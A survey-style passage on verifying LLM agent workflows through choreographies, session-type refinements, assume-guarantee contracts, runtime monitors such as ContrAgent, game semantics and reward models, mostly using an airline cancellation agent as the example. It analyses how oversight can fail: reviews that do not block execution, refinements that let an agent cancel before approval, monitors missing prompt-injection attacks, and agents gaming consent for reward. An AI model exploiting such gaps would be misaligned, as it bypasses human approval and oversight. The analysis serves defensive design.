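Bollig and colleagues prove that if these control messages are ignored, the projected programs have exactly the same complete runs as the global program. They also prove deadlock-freedom, meaning that any partial run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one. They checked all their results in Lean. The theorems concern runs that finish, so they assume that every loop stops. Bollig and colleagues leave model calls that never return to future work, so a workflow proved deadlock-free can still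 hang if a model provider is down.

The proofs also apply to workflows that a model writes while the system is running. In a test of this, six models tried to write a program that divides the calculation (2−4)·(2+3) + 3/(3−x) among three calculators, with the whole answer defined as 0 when x = 3. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to produce a program that passed ZipperGen's checks.

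| Model | Runs with an accepted program | Runs with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 14B (each) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt every time but gave the most wrong answers. When x = 3, the faulty programs set only the division to 0, which gives −10. They were still free of deadlock and coordinated the three calculators correctly. The models are old and the test is tiny, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a well-formed protocol can produce a wrong result with any model.

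### A review that comes too late

The first example in the ZipperGen paper shows how the same gap can affect human oversight. A Planner makes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If so, the Planner sends it to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to an Orchestrator. Then, whether or not there is a review, the Planner sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator waits for both the critique and the result before writing a summary.

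The workflow is deadlock-free, and every message arrives where it should, but the Executor doesn't wait for the Reviewer. Bollig and colleagues write that the review "influences the final outcome but does not block execution". If the plan is to cancel reservation R, the booking may be gone before the Reviewer has opened the message, and the critique could then only improve the summary.

Two other features weaken the review. The Planner decides whether a review happens, so if the Planner is a language model, it can exempt its own plans. The Reviewer also has no way to reject the plan, because its critique is only text and no branch depends on it.

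None of this is a fault in ZipperGen, and running a review in parallel makes sense when the work is easy to undo. For an irreversible action, the developer needs a different workflow. With the reports to the Orchestrator left out, it could be:

```
msg Planner(plan) -> Reviewer(plan)
act Reviewer: ok = review(plan)
if ok@Reviewer then {
    msg Reviewer(plan) -> Executor(plan)
    act Executor: result = execute(plan)
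}
```

Now the Reviewer owns the branch, every plan goes to review, and the Executor receives the plan from the Reviewer after approval. Projection preserves this order in the separate programs. Both workflows are deadlock-free, so checking for deadlock doesn't help anyone choose between them. They differ on a safety property, "no execution before approval", which someone has to think of and check the workflow against.

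### Protocol refinements written by models

Language models can also rewrite existing protocols. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, a tool that takes one participant's local type and generates refinements, meaning subtypes that can safely replace it.

When messages wait in queues, the order of some steps no longer matters, so more replacements are safe than those described above. *Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely* (2025) gives the example of a participant that receives a value from one neighbour and then sends a message to another. If the outgoing message doesn't depend on the incoming one, the participant can send first to save time without breaking the system's guarantees. No algorithm can decide in every case whether one type is a valid refinement of another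 in this wider sense. Syntropy therefore uses a checker that accepts only valid refinements but rejects some valid ones too.

The researchers fine-tuned small open models on pairs of types and refinements, then tested them on 100 protocols. Without checking, their main model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote grammatical types 85% of the time, and the checker accepted 60.4% of those. Syntropy can also check while the model writes. It abandons a draft as soon as no ending could make it valid, and it tests each finished type. With these checks, the figures rose to 96.7% and 99.2%, but the model used about three times as many tokens. The 99.2% is less impressive than it looks because the final filter and the scoring use essentially the same method. The 60.4%, up from 9.7% before fine-tuning, is a better measure of what the model had learned.

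The team also tried two much larger models without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 produced refinements for only 18% of the protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, although nearly all the grammatical refinements were valid. Both models received prompts that were written for the fine-tuned models and used an unusual notation, which may explain part of the low coverage.

Even a valid refinement can remove oversight. Suppose the agent's part of a protocol is to wait for approval and then cancel:

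`H?approval. B!cancel. end`

The rules let a participant move a send ahead of a receive, so this is a valid refinement:

`B!cancel. H?approval. end`

Every message still arrives and nobody gets stuck, but the agent now cancels the booking before it has approval. It is the fault of the review workflow again, this time introduced by a step that comes with a proof of correctness. The protocol is only protected if a refusal leads somewhere else:

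`H&{ approve. B!cancel. end,  deny. B!keep. end }`

Here the agent can't send `cancel` early, because after a `deny` the booking system should receive `keep`.

The approver's type also needs protection. It includes `A⊕{approve. end, deny. end}`, and a refinement may remove some of the messages that the approver is allowed to send. `A⊕{approve. end}` is therefore a valid replacement, even though it describes an approver that can only approve. A developer who lets a tool refine such a protocol should either prevent the tool from changing the approver's type or check separately that `deny` is still there.

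## Behavioural contracts

If a customer or a booking system departs from its session type, the guarantees for the whole exchange lapse, and the types don't specify what the other participants must still do. A behavioural contract specifies this by setting out what a component guarantees as long as its partners meet stated assumptions.

The idea comes from ordinary programming. In a 1992 paper on "design by contract", the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gave each routine a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must then ensure. An airline's cancel tool could have the precondition that the reservation exists and its flight hasn't left, and the postcondition that the reservation no longer exists and the customer has a refund. The agent is at fault if it calls the tool for yesterday's flight, and the tool is at fault if it cancels someone else's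 booking.

A postcondition specifies what the result of one call must be given its input, so Meyer's contracts are input-output requirements that divide responsibility between the caller and the routine. They can't express a rule about the order of calls unless the program records earlier events so that a precondition can refer to them. Later researchers extended contracts to whole exchanges.

### Interface automata

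In 2001 Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata, transition systems with inputs, outputs and internal steps. If a state has no step for some input, the specification includes the assumption that the component's environment won't send that input in that state.

In *Interface-based Design 4*, Henzinger describes a component that sends messages over an unreliable channel. If the channel refuses a message, the component tries once more, and after a second refusal it outputs "fail". Its user can only handle "ok", so two refusals lead the pair to an error state, where one side produces an output that the other can't accept.

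A strict check would reject this pair, but de Alfaro and Henzinger call two components compatible if some environment can keep them out of error states. A channel that never refuses twice is such an environment, so the combined interface includes the new assumption that the channel behaves this way. An agent program that only handles successful cancellations could pass de Alfaro and Henzinger's check with a booking tool that sometimes fails, but someone would still have to find out whether the airline's database meets the resulting assumption.

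One interface can replace another if it assumes no more about its environment and guarantees no less.

### Compliance and replacement in web services

*A Theory of Contracts for Web Services*, by Castagna, Gesbert and Padovani, describes clients and services in a small language based on CCS. In a service's contract, `σ + τ` lets the client choose how to continue, while `σ ⊕ τ` leaves the choice to the service. A client's contract can also contain `e`, which means the client can stop successfully.

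At any point, a client or service is ready for some set of actions, and internal choices may make several such sets possible. A client complies with a service if two conditions hold:

- For every set the client may be ready for and every set the service may be ready for, either the client can stop successfully or some action in one set has its counterpart in the other.
- After any joint step, the rest of the client complies with the rest of the service.

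This definition distinguishes the two booking agents, even though their traces are identical. A customer who wants only a voucher is written `ā.c̄.e`. This customer complies with the open agent, `a.(b + c)`, which is ready for both b and c after the request. The customer does not comply with the committed agent, which may be ready only for b, the refund, so the customer could get stuck. A customer who will take either, `ā.(b̄.e + c̄.e)`, complies with both agents.

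*Loosening the notions of compliance and sub-behaviour in client/server systems* (2013) notes that compliance ensures completion only for the client. If the agent is the client and the booking system is the service, the agent could reserve a seat and stop successfully while the booking system is still waiting for payment.

Castagna and colleagues first consider a strict definition of replacement, under which a new service can replace an old one if every client that complies with the old one also complies with the new one. Removing an internal choice is then safe, because a client that can handle either outcome can handle just one of them. In their example, a shop answers a login with either "invalid" or "valid". A shop that always answers "valid" is an acceptable replacement because clients can still finish their business, even though thieves can too. The same reasoning made it valid to refine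 a human approver into one that could only approve. To rule out such replacements, the contract needs a separate guarantee about when the service refuses.

Adding an option to a service can be unsafe. Suppose the shop introduces one-click ordering, which lets a client buy immediately after receiving the catalogue. An old client may already attempt this because its developer wrote it for several shops. The old shop never accepted the attempt, so it didn't matter what the client would have done next. The new shop accepts it, and the client may then get stuck. Session subtyping avoids the problem because the client's type lists every message it may send.

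Castagna and colleagues solve this problem with a filter that blocks certain actions at certain points. Here it would block a purchase straight after the catalogue but allow one later. Under their looser definition, a new service can replace an old one if some filter makes it safe for the old clients, and an algorithm can decide whether such a filter exists. Sikaroudi's Concordat similarly withholds the write tools until the customer says yes. A filter could also help when an airline adds a tool such as `quick_cancel`, because an agent that used to get an error when it called the non-existent tool might now cancel a booking.

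### The airline rule as a contract

An assume-guarantee contract describes a component by properties of traces. *Un modele générique de contrat* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) developed a general version for systems built from components. A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, each a set of traces. A component satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce is either in G or outside A.

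For the airline, with c standing for any change to a booking, the contract could be:

```
Assume:     always (if yes(c) then from_holder(c))
            always (if lookup(c) then current(c))

Guarantee:  (not do(c)) W describe(c)
            always (if describe(c) then ((not do(c)) W yes(c)))
            always (if describe(c) then accurate(c))
```

The first assumption is that the person agreeing to a change is the customer who holds the booking. The second is that the booking system's lookups return current data. The first two guarantees are the earlier confirmation rule. The third requires the agent to describe each change accurately, which it can't reliably do if lookups return old data.

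Together, the assumptions and guarantees imply that the agent changes a booking only if its holder has agreed to an accurate description. Assume-guarantee reasoning establishes such a result one component at a time, so each team can check its own component. The login page must guarantee that only the holder can enter the chat, the booking system must guarantee current data, and the agent must meet its own guarantee under those conditions.

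Circular assumptions, where each component's guarantee depends on the other's, need care. Suppose the agent promises to eventually send a cancellation if the booking system eventually unlocks the reservation, and the booking system promises to eventually unlock it if the agent eventually sends the cancellation. Both can wait forever without breaking either promise. Circular reasoning is valid for safety properties if each component keeps its guarantee at every step until after the other has broken its own, because then neither can be the first to break its guarantee.

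### Blame and vacuous satisfaction

The contract also determines who is at fault:

| Event | Assumption | Guarantee | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels after pushback | Holds | Fails | Agent |
| An impostor says yes and the agent cancels | Fails | Holds | Environment |
| The agent describes a refund from an outdated lookup | Fails | Fails | Environment |
| A lookup is outdated and the agent cancels after pushback | Fails | Fails | Environment |

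The last row is a mistake. The outdated lookup has nothing to do with consent, but it puts the trace outside A. Any trace outside A satisfies the contract vacuously, so one wrong fare early in the call would excuse the agent from every guarantee.

The simplest repair is to split the contract so that each guarantee depends only on the assumptions it needs. For example, the accuracy guarantee assumes current data, but "No change without a prior yes" needs no assumption. Some design tools also require the environment to satisfy the assumption, so the system is faulty if the assumption fails, even if the component has not violated its contract.

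If a contract's guarantee is impossible, an agent can satisfy the contract only when its assumption fails. Game semantics addresses whether an agent can meet a guarantee against every customer the assumption permits.

### Temporal contracts for agents

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply assume-guarantee contracts to language-model agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their tool, ContrAgent, grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of them work. Its contracts are temporal-logic formulas over finite traces, built from simple tests such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an input matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made.

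ContrAgent tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately, and gives each contract one of three values:

- **Idle:** no continuation of the trace can satisfy the assumption.
- **Fail:** the assumption may still hold, but no continuation can satisfy the guarantee.
- **Active:** neither of these is settled.

During a live run, ContrAgent blocks any event that would make a contract idle or fail. If an event would break an assumption, ContrAgent therefore blocks it instead of freeing the agent from its duties. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has done. If an action is still due when the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent, and the contract fails if the agent doesn't act.

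The vacuity problem recurs when ContrAgent scores a finished trace. Suppose the agent cancels without consent, and a later lookup breaks the contract's assumption. A live monitor would have blocked the cancellation, but the assumption is false for the finished trace, so ContrAgent treats the contract as idle and doesn't count the cancellation as a violation. Xiao and colleagues prove that live monitoring and scoring the finished trace give the same verdict for safety guarantees, but only when the assumption holds for the complete trace.

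They tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The procedures permit some of these tasks and forbid others.

| Method | Success on permitted tasks | Correct blocking of forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
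| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt's score on forbidden tasks fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate on permitted tasks fell to 68%, because a monitor can't make a model more capable.

These results show that enforcement works well when the formal rules are right. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the benchmark's own structured procedures, which is easier than starting from an ordinary policy document. Even so, in 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts caught only about 75% of violations. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all the misses to rules the contracts don't cover.

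One study wrote contracts from the policy documents of the successor to *τ-bench* and scored recorded runs against them. In the airline domain, GPT-4.1 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 40% of tasks, but did so without breaking a rule on only 28%. For o4-mini, the figures were 38% and 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 36% to zero, mostly because it broke the rule against writing to customers and calling tools in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it scored 26%.

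ContrAgent can check the 37 rules in this test from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. The confirmation rule is not among them because it depends on what the customer wrote.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recorded attacks on 22 models. Their contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless runs. They used the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed agent wouldn't have, to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate. Most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor of tool calls had nothing to block.

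### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, stays closer to Meyer. A contract has four parts:

- **Preconditions** must hold before the session starts.
- **Invariants** must hold in every state. One example is that the agent has not revealed personal information.
- **Governance policies** restrict individual actions, for example through a spending limit.
- **Recovery mechanisms** respond to violations, for example by asking the model to try again.

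Invariants and governance policies can be hard (the agent must never break them) or soft (it may break them briefly). The preconditions cover only the start, so the contract provides no way to assign blame to a customer or tool for something that happens later. Each constraint also applies to a single state or action, so the confirmation rule can be expressed only if the state includes a field such as "the customer has agreed to c", which another program has to fill in. Bhardwaj lists this dependence on precomputed fields as a limitation.

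Since language models are unpredictable, Bhardwaj replaces strict satisfaction with "(p, δ, k)-satisfaction". If the preconditions hold, the agent must meet two conditions over a session:

- With probability at least p, it never breaks a hard constraint.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it satisfies drops below 1 − δ, that share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

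Bhardwaj uses a calculation to show the value of recovery. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that none goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. But the second figure excludes repaired violations, and the agent still commits one violation per 100 steps on average. That rate may be acceptable if the violations are lapses in tone, but not if they are irreversible cancellations.

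Bhardwaj also applies assume-guarantee reasoning to chains of agents, in which each agent's output must satisfy the next agent's precondition. If five agents each keep their contracts with probability 0.95 and each of the four handoffs works with probability 0.98, the chain works about 71% of the time, assuming failures are independent. If the agents tend to fail in the same sessions, the chain succeeds more often than that, although Bhardwaj warns that the estimate is too optimistic when agents share a model, because their failures are correlated. Shared failures are more dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

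### The drift bound

Agents may also drift away from their instructions during a long session. Bhardwaj scores drift, D, from 0 to 1 by combining the share of constraints the agent breaks with a measure of how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference. The theory assumes that drift follows this equation:

`dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW`

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. Drift and correction balance when α = γD, so average drift settles at α/γ.

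This is a standard result about the equation, and it applies to agents only if they behave as the equation describes. The rate of drift must stay constant, the correction must grow in proportion to the drift, and the session must last long enough for the drift to settle. Bhardwaj notes that short sessions may not meet the last condition. Bhardwaj also emphasises that average drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but the drift score can't exceed 1 in any case.

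The evidence for the equation is weak. The equation predicts that average drift changes fastest at the start and then levels off. In 12-turn sessions with four models, drift instead stayed fairly flat and then rose in the second half. For GPT-5.2, it was about 0.083 for the first eight turns and reached 0.169 by the twelfth. Bhardwaj reads the results as confirming the theory, with a moderate fit (R² between 0.49 and 0.75). Bhardwaj computes drift only for agents with a contract, so there is no comparison with agents without one. In a separate test, switching off recovery left average drift unchanged to three decimal places for all four models, so there is no sign that recovery reduced drift.

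### The violations that agents supposedly miss

In the first of two evaluations, Bhardwaj tested the system on a benchmark of 200 synthetic traces, each five to eight steps long, with the violations already labelled. This test did not use a live model. The system found every violation, which shows that it applies its rules consistently.

The second consisted of 1,980 live sessions, all using a contract for a financial adviser. The main comparison covered seven models, each with 30 six-turn sessions under the contract and 30 without it. Agents under the contract had its rules in their prompts and were asked to try again after a soft violation. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

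Agents under the contract averaged 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, depending on the model. Bhardwaj concludes that agents without a contract "miss entirely" such violations, and compares contracts to software tests, which reveal bugs without causing them.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that the contract revealed violations already present in ordinary behaviour. Bhardwaj later ran the same evaluator on sessions without the contract and found only 0.0 to 0.3 soft violations per session. Either the agents broke more soft rules under the contract, or the evaluator worked differently in the two cases and the numbers aren't comparable.

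The figures for GPT-5.2 suggest a measurement problem. It averaged 6.07 violations per session with a contract and none without one. Together with the reported effect size of 33.82, this implies that 28 of its 30 sessions with a contract had six violations and the other two had seven. That is almost exactly one per turn, across ten financial tasks. A check may be failing automatically whenever the contract is active, perhaps because a field is missing. A model that breaks the same rule in every answer would produce the same pattern, so distinguishing the two explanations would require a breakdown of violations by constraint.

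Vacuity also affects the overall reliability score. When Bhardwaj removed the soft constraints from GPT-5.2's contract, the score rose from 0.949 to 0.975 because there were fewer rules to break. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and warns that high scores on a shallow contract could create a false sense of security.

The results for hard constraints are better evidence of a change in behaviour. Compliance rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The software logged hard violations without blocking or correcting them, so the improvement probably came from putting the rules in the prompt.

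## Game semantics and strategies against an unpredictable partner

An airline could write a contract that no agent can keep. To keep a contract, an agent must always have an acceptable reply to whatever the customer may do at each point. Game semantics describes an exchange this way, as a game between a system and its environment.

### From debates to programs

In the 1950s the logician Paul Lorenzen explained logical validity through debate. A Proponent defends a formula against an Opponent's challenges, and the formula is valid if the Proponent can win whatever the Opponent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) traces the game semantics of programming languages back to these dialogues through Andreas Blass's games for linear logic.

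Blass's games are already close to interaction protocols. His *Is game semantics necessary?* describes a data type as a server, together with the steps a client goes through to get data from it. Formally, a protocol is a pair (H, N). H is a set of finite histories that includes every beginning of each history in it, and N specifies whether the client, the server or nobody acts next after each history. In `A & B`, the client chooses which of the two to receive, and in `A ⊕ B` the server chooses. Session types also use `&` for external choice and `⊕` for internal choice.

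The approach became prominent through work on PCF, a small language for computing functions. Researchers wanted a mathematical model to give two pieces of PCF code the same meaning exactly when no surrounding program could tell them apart. The standard model, which interpreted code as functions, failed this test because it included functions that no PCF program can compute. In 1993 two teams independently found models based on games. *Full Abstraction for PCF* (Abramsky, Jagadeesan and Malacaria, 2013) and *On Full Abstraction for PCF* (Hyland and Ong, 2000) describe these models. So even for a language that only computes functions, it helped to describe how each piece of code interacts with its surroundings.

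### Moves, plays and strategies

*Semantics of Interaction* (Abramsky, 2013) gives a simplified definition of a game between a system, called the Player, and its environment, called the Opponent. A game consists of a set of moves, a label on each move showing who makes it, and a set of legal plays. The two sides alternate moves, starting with the Opponent, and every beginning of a legal play is also legal.

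A strategy σ is a set of legal plays that each end with a reply by the Player. It satisfies three conditions:

- σ contains the empty play.
- If σ contains the play `s a b`, it also contains `s`.
- If σ contains both `s a b` and `s a c`, then b = c.

The play `s a b` means "after the history s, if the Opponent does a, reply with b". A strategy is therefore still a function from histories to replies. The game also specifies which histories can occur and who controls each step. A strategy is total if it has a reply to every legal move by the Opponent.

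As Koenig (2022) explains in *Grounding Game Semantics in Categorical Algebra*, game semantics concentrates on the structure of the interaction, although some versions add a simple condition for winning. It assigns no payoffs, unlike game theory, which studies what rational players do when they prefer some outcomes to others. *The far side of the cube* (2019) recommends thinking of a dialogue instead of a game.

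For the airline, the customer is the Opponent. Suppose the agent has just described the cancellation of reservation R and asked whether to go ahead. A total strategy needs a reply to each of these moves:

| Customer's move | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| "Yes, cancel it" | Cancel R and confirm |
| "No" | Keep R and ask what else the customer needs |
| "I suppose so" | Ask for a clear yes or no |
| "How much will I get back?" | State the refund and ask again |
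| Silence for ten minutes | Keep R and close the chat |

Silence has to count as a move, or the agent's turn would never come. The agent program can use a timer to generate this move. The confirmation rule forbids cancelling in the last four rows but doesn't specify the replies, so many strategies comply with it.

In Hyland and Ong's games, players follow "principles of civil conversation". A player may answer only a question that the other has asked, and must answer the latest open question first. Suppose the agent asks whether to cancel R, the customer responds by asking about an upgrade, and the agent asks whether to book it. If the customer then says yes, that approves the upgrade, and the question about R stays open. This rule links each yes to one change even if the customer doesn't name it. Real customers, however, may mean a single yes to cover both changes.

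The two PCF models also differ in how much a player remembers. Abramsky and colleagues use history-free strategies, which depend only on the Opponent's last move. An agent that worked this way couldn't tell a yes to "shall I cancel R?" from a yes to "are you still there?", unless the move itself recorded the difference. Hyland and Ong let the reply depend on a "view", the part of the history that matters at that point. A language model given summaries of old messages also has only part of the history, but no exact rules determine what the summaries keep.

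### Composition and hidden moves

An agent deals with the booking system as well as the customer. Abramsky combines two strategies by "parallel composition plus hiding", which works as follows:

1. The customer makes a move, such as asking when a flight leaves.
2. The agent's strategy either answers the customer or sends a request to the booking system.
3. The booking system's strategy treats that request as an Opponent's move and replies.
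4. The agent and booking system continue until the agent answers the customer.
5. The moves between the agent and the booking system are then deleted, leaving only what the customer sees.

The result is another strategy, which can be combined with further components in the same way. *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017) identifies this as a key difference from earlier games in logic, such as Lorenzen's.

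Hiding deletes the call that cancels R, so violations of the confirmation rule can go undetected. If the agent cancels R after pushback and then writes "Is there anything else?", the combined strategy shows no violation. A specifier has to check the rule before hiding the moves the rule mentions.

Combining two total strategies can also produce one that isn't total. The agent and the booking system might answer each other's messages forever while the customer waits. Abramsky prevents this with a winning condition, which designates some infinite plays as wins for the Player. A winning strategy must be total, and every infinite play that follows it must be a win.

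The agent's condition has the form of an assume-guarantee contract: if its exchange with the booking system is acceptable, its exchange with the customer must be a win. Suppose the agent and the booking system both have winning strategies but interact with each other forever. The booking system's strategy wins, so their exchange is acceptable. The agent's strategy also wins, so its exchange with the customer must be one of the designated infinite plays. This contradicts the fact that the customer has seen only finitely many moves. Winning strategies therefore never leave the customer waiting in this way.

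### A promise that no agent can keep

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied reactive synthesis, the problem of automatically constructing a system that meets a temporal-logic specification whatever its environment does. A specification is realisable if such a system exists. This is a stronger requirement than being satisfiable:

```
Satisfiable: some run satisfies the specification.
Realisable:  some strategy satisfies the specification
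             against every sequence of environment moves.
```

Suppose the airline wants the agent to make a change c eventually, and never without a yes:

`(eventually do(c)) and ((not do(c)) W yes(c))`

This is satisfiable, since a run in which the customer says yes and the agent makes the change satisfies both parts. But it isn't realisable, because no strategy for the agent works against a customer who never says yes. If the agent makes the change, it breaks the second part, and if it doesn't, it breaks the first. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the customer decides whether to say yes.

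Engineers meet the same problem in hardware and software. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives an example in which the environment can refuse to turn on a signal that the system needs. Adding the assumption that the signal comes on infinitely often makes the specification realisable. The airline could similarly assume that the customer eventually agrees:

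`if eventually yes(c) then ((eventually do(c)) and ((not do(c)) W yes(c)))`

An agent can now win by waiting for the yes and then making the change, provided that the booking system works.

### The cost of assuming a yes

A much worse agent can also win, because any run that breaks the assumption satisfies the formula vacuously. If the customer leaves the chat without saying yes, the agent can cancel the booking anyway and still win.

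As in the airline contract, the safety property needs no assumption, so it can stand outside the conditional:

`((not do(c)) W yes(c)) and (if eventually yes(c) then eventually do(c))`

The agent must now wait for each customer to say yes, and must make the change only for those who do. The airline no longer promises that the change will happen. It should also add the earlier exception for customers who withdraw, since this formula would still require the change after "actually, don't".

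Stronger assumptions about the environment can make an agent less responsive. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, discuss a device that must eventually grant every request but may not grant one immediately after a cancel signal. An environment that always sends "cancel" makes this impossible. Assuming that "cancel" never arrives makes the requirement achievable, but the synthesised device would ignore the signal. Similarly, an airline that assumes customers never change their minds could get an agent that ignores a customer who says "wait, stop".

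Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for assumptions that the environment can meet by itself and that restrict it as little as possible. Sometimes no single weakest assumption exists, and in other cases finding a minimal one is computationally hard.

Another common assumption is that persistence eventually works. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016), a sender uses a channel that can lose packets, and a packet sent repeatedly is assumed to get an acknowledgement eventually. If the airline assumed that a customer who is asked repeatedly will eventually agree, pestering would be a winning strategy. Resending a packet does no harm, but consent obtained by pestering is worth little. The game doesn't represent this difference unless someone adds a limit on how often the agent may ask.

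Silence is also a problem, because an agent can't tell whether a customer who stops replying has left or is looking for a credit card. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes a similar problem for an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among clients. The arbiter can't tell whether a client has stopped responding or will release the resource later. The ten-minute timer gives the agent a definite event to act on, but it also cuts off some slow customers.

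### Pact and agents with interests

Realisability allows for a customer who might do anything. Game theory instead uses what the participants want to predict what they will do. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, bring this into choreographic programming, the approach that ZipperGen uses. They argue that a choreography states what each participant should do but gives no reason why a self-interested agent would do it. (An unrelated language for orchestrating agents, from Pact Lang, has the same name.)

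Their example is the sale of a book. An ordinary choreography fixes how the seller calculates the price and when the buyer accepts. Pact makes three additions:

- `seller.choose(float)` leaves the price to the seller, and `buyer.choose(bool)` leaves acceptance to the buyer.
- `buyer.values(book.quality)` declares that the buyer cares about the book's quality, without stating how much.
- `world.choose(float)` sets the quality outside either party's control, so each participant can supply its own beliefs about it.

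These additions turn the protocol into a formal game. A solver then calculates each side's choices, with each side simulating the other's reasoning to a chosen depth. At depth zero, the buyer takes a high price as a strong sign of quality. A seller who anticipates this charges a high price whatever the quality. With deeper reasoning, the buyer trusts the price less, and the probability of acceptance evens out across prices. This reproduces part of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't judge quality before they pay.

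The same method could expose a problem with the airline agent. If its developers reward completed changes, the agent may gain by treating "I suppose so" as a yes. Someone using Pact could include that incentive and calculate when it would lead to an unapproved cancellation. Realistic values are hard to find, though, because nobody can determine a language model's preferences from its reward.

Gopinathan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They have not yet given Pact a formal semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct. The book sale is a calculation, and no language model plays the buyer or seller.

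No published experiment appears to have applied game semantics proper to language-model agents. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) surveys work on payoffs, equilibria and related ideas. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "game semantics", but for the meanings players can read into a game's moves. LLMbda, the agent language of Garby and colleagues, might be a good place to start applying game semantics, because it extends the lambda calculus, as PCF does.

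### Probabilities, quality and the list of moves

The realisability check is probably the most useful part for a specifier today. Existing software can do it automatically, such as Strix, the program used by the repair tool in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021). An airline could therefore learn that a requirement is impossible before blaming a model for failing it.

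A positive result is less informative because it shows only that a winning strategy exists, not that the model will follow it. Withholding tools removes forbidden moves from the game but, like monitoring, can't make the model take required ones.

The basic theory also allows only one reply to each history, whereas a language model samples its replies. Probabilistic versions of game semantics exist, including one from 2002 cited in *Innocent Strategies are Sheaves over Plays* (2014). Realisability, however, requires success against every possible customer. "Settle the complaint within ten messages" is unrealisable because a customer can reject every offer, yet an agent might manage it 95% of the time. An airline would want to specify that percentage. It would probably also care whether the agent was polite, but a winning condition doesn't distinguish a curt cancellation from a considerate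 one.

The list of moves is the hardest thing to supply. The table of customer replies has five rows, but customers can write anything, so a program has to assign each message to a row. If the program records "I suppose so" as a yes, the agent can follow a winning strategy and still cancel a booking that the customer wanted to keep.

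## Reward models and rubrics

A developer can score behaviour without listing the customer's possible moves. A person or a model reads the conversation as the customer wrote it, including replies such as "I suppose so", and judges how well the agent responded. Developers use the scores to compare agents, choose among candidate responses and train models.

### The case for scoring

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a trip because her father has died. One agent replies "Cancellation fee $75. Confirm?" Another offers condolences, mentions that the airline may waive the fee, and asks whether to go ahead. Both replies satisfy the confirmation rule. Almost everyone would prefer the second, but the reason is hard to write in a form that a program can check. A rule that requires condolences whenever a message mentions a death would also apply when nobody has died, such as when a customer is flying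 to a murder-mystery weekend.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. To train safer agents, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) relies on the related fact that checking a response is easier than producing it.

Scores are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and supply the score. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how written criteria extend this training to tasks with no checkable answer. A protocol check alone would give the two bereavement replies the same score, so training on it would not favour the kinder one.

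Graded scores are especially useful when a task is hard. Many of the systems below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of runs for each task, gives run i a reward R_i, and calculates its advantage:

`advantage_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely. If every run in a group fails and gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a small model early in training and found that 96.5% failed, which left 85.6% of the groups without a single success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs carried a useful signal, such as a valid step towards the goal. Training can use that signal if each step is scored, rather than only whether the final result passes or fails.

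### Reward models fitted to preferences

The older way to get scores is to collect comparisons. People see two responses, A and B, to the same prompt x and choose the better one. A reward model r gives each response a number, and the usual assumption is that the difference between the numbers determines the probability of each choice:

`P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))`

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses that r scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

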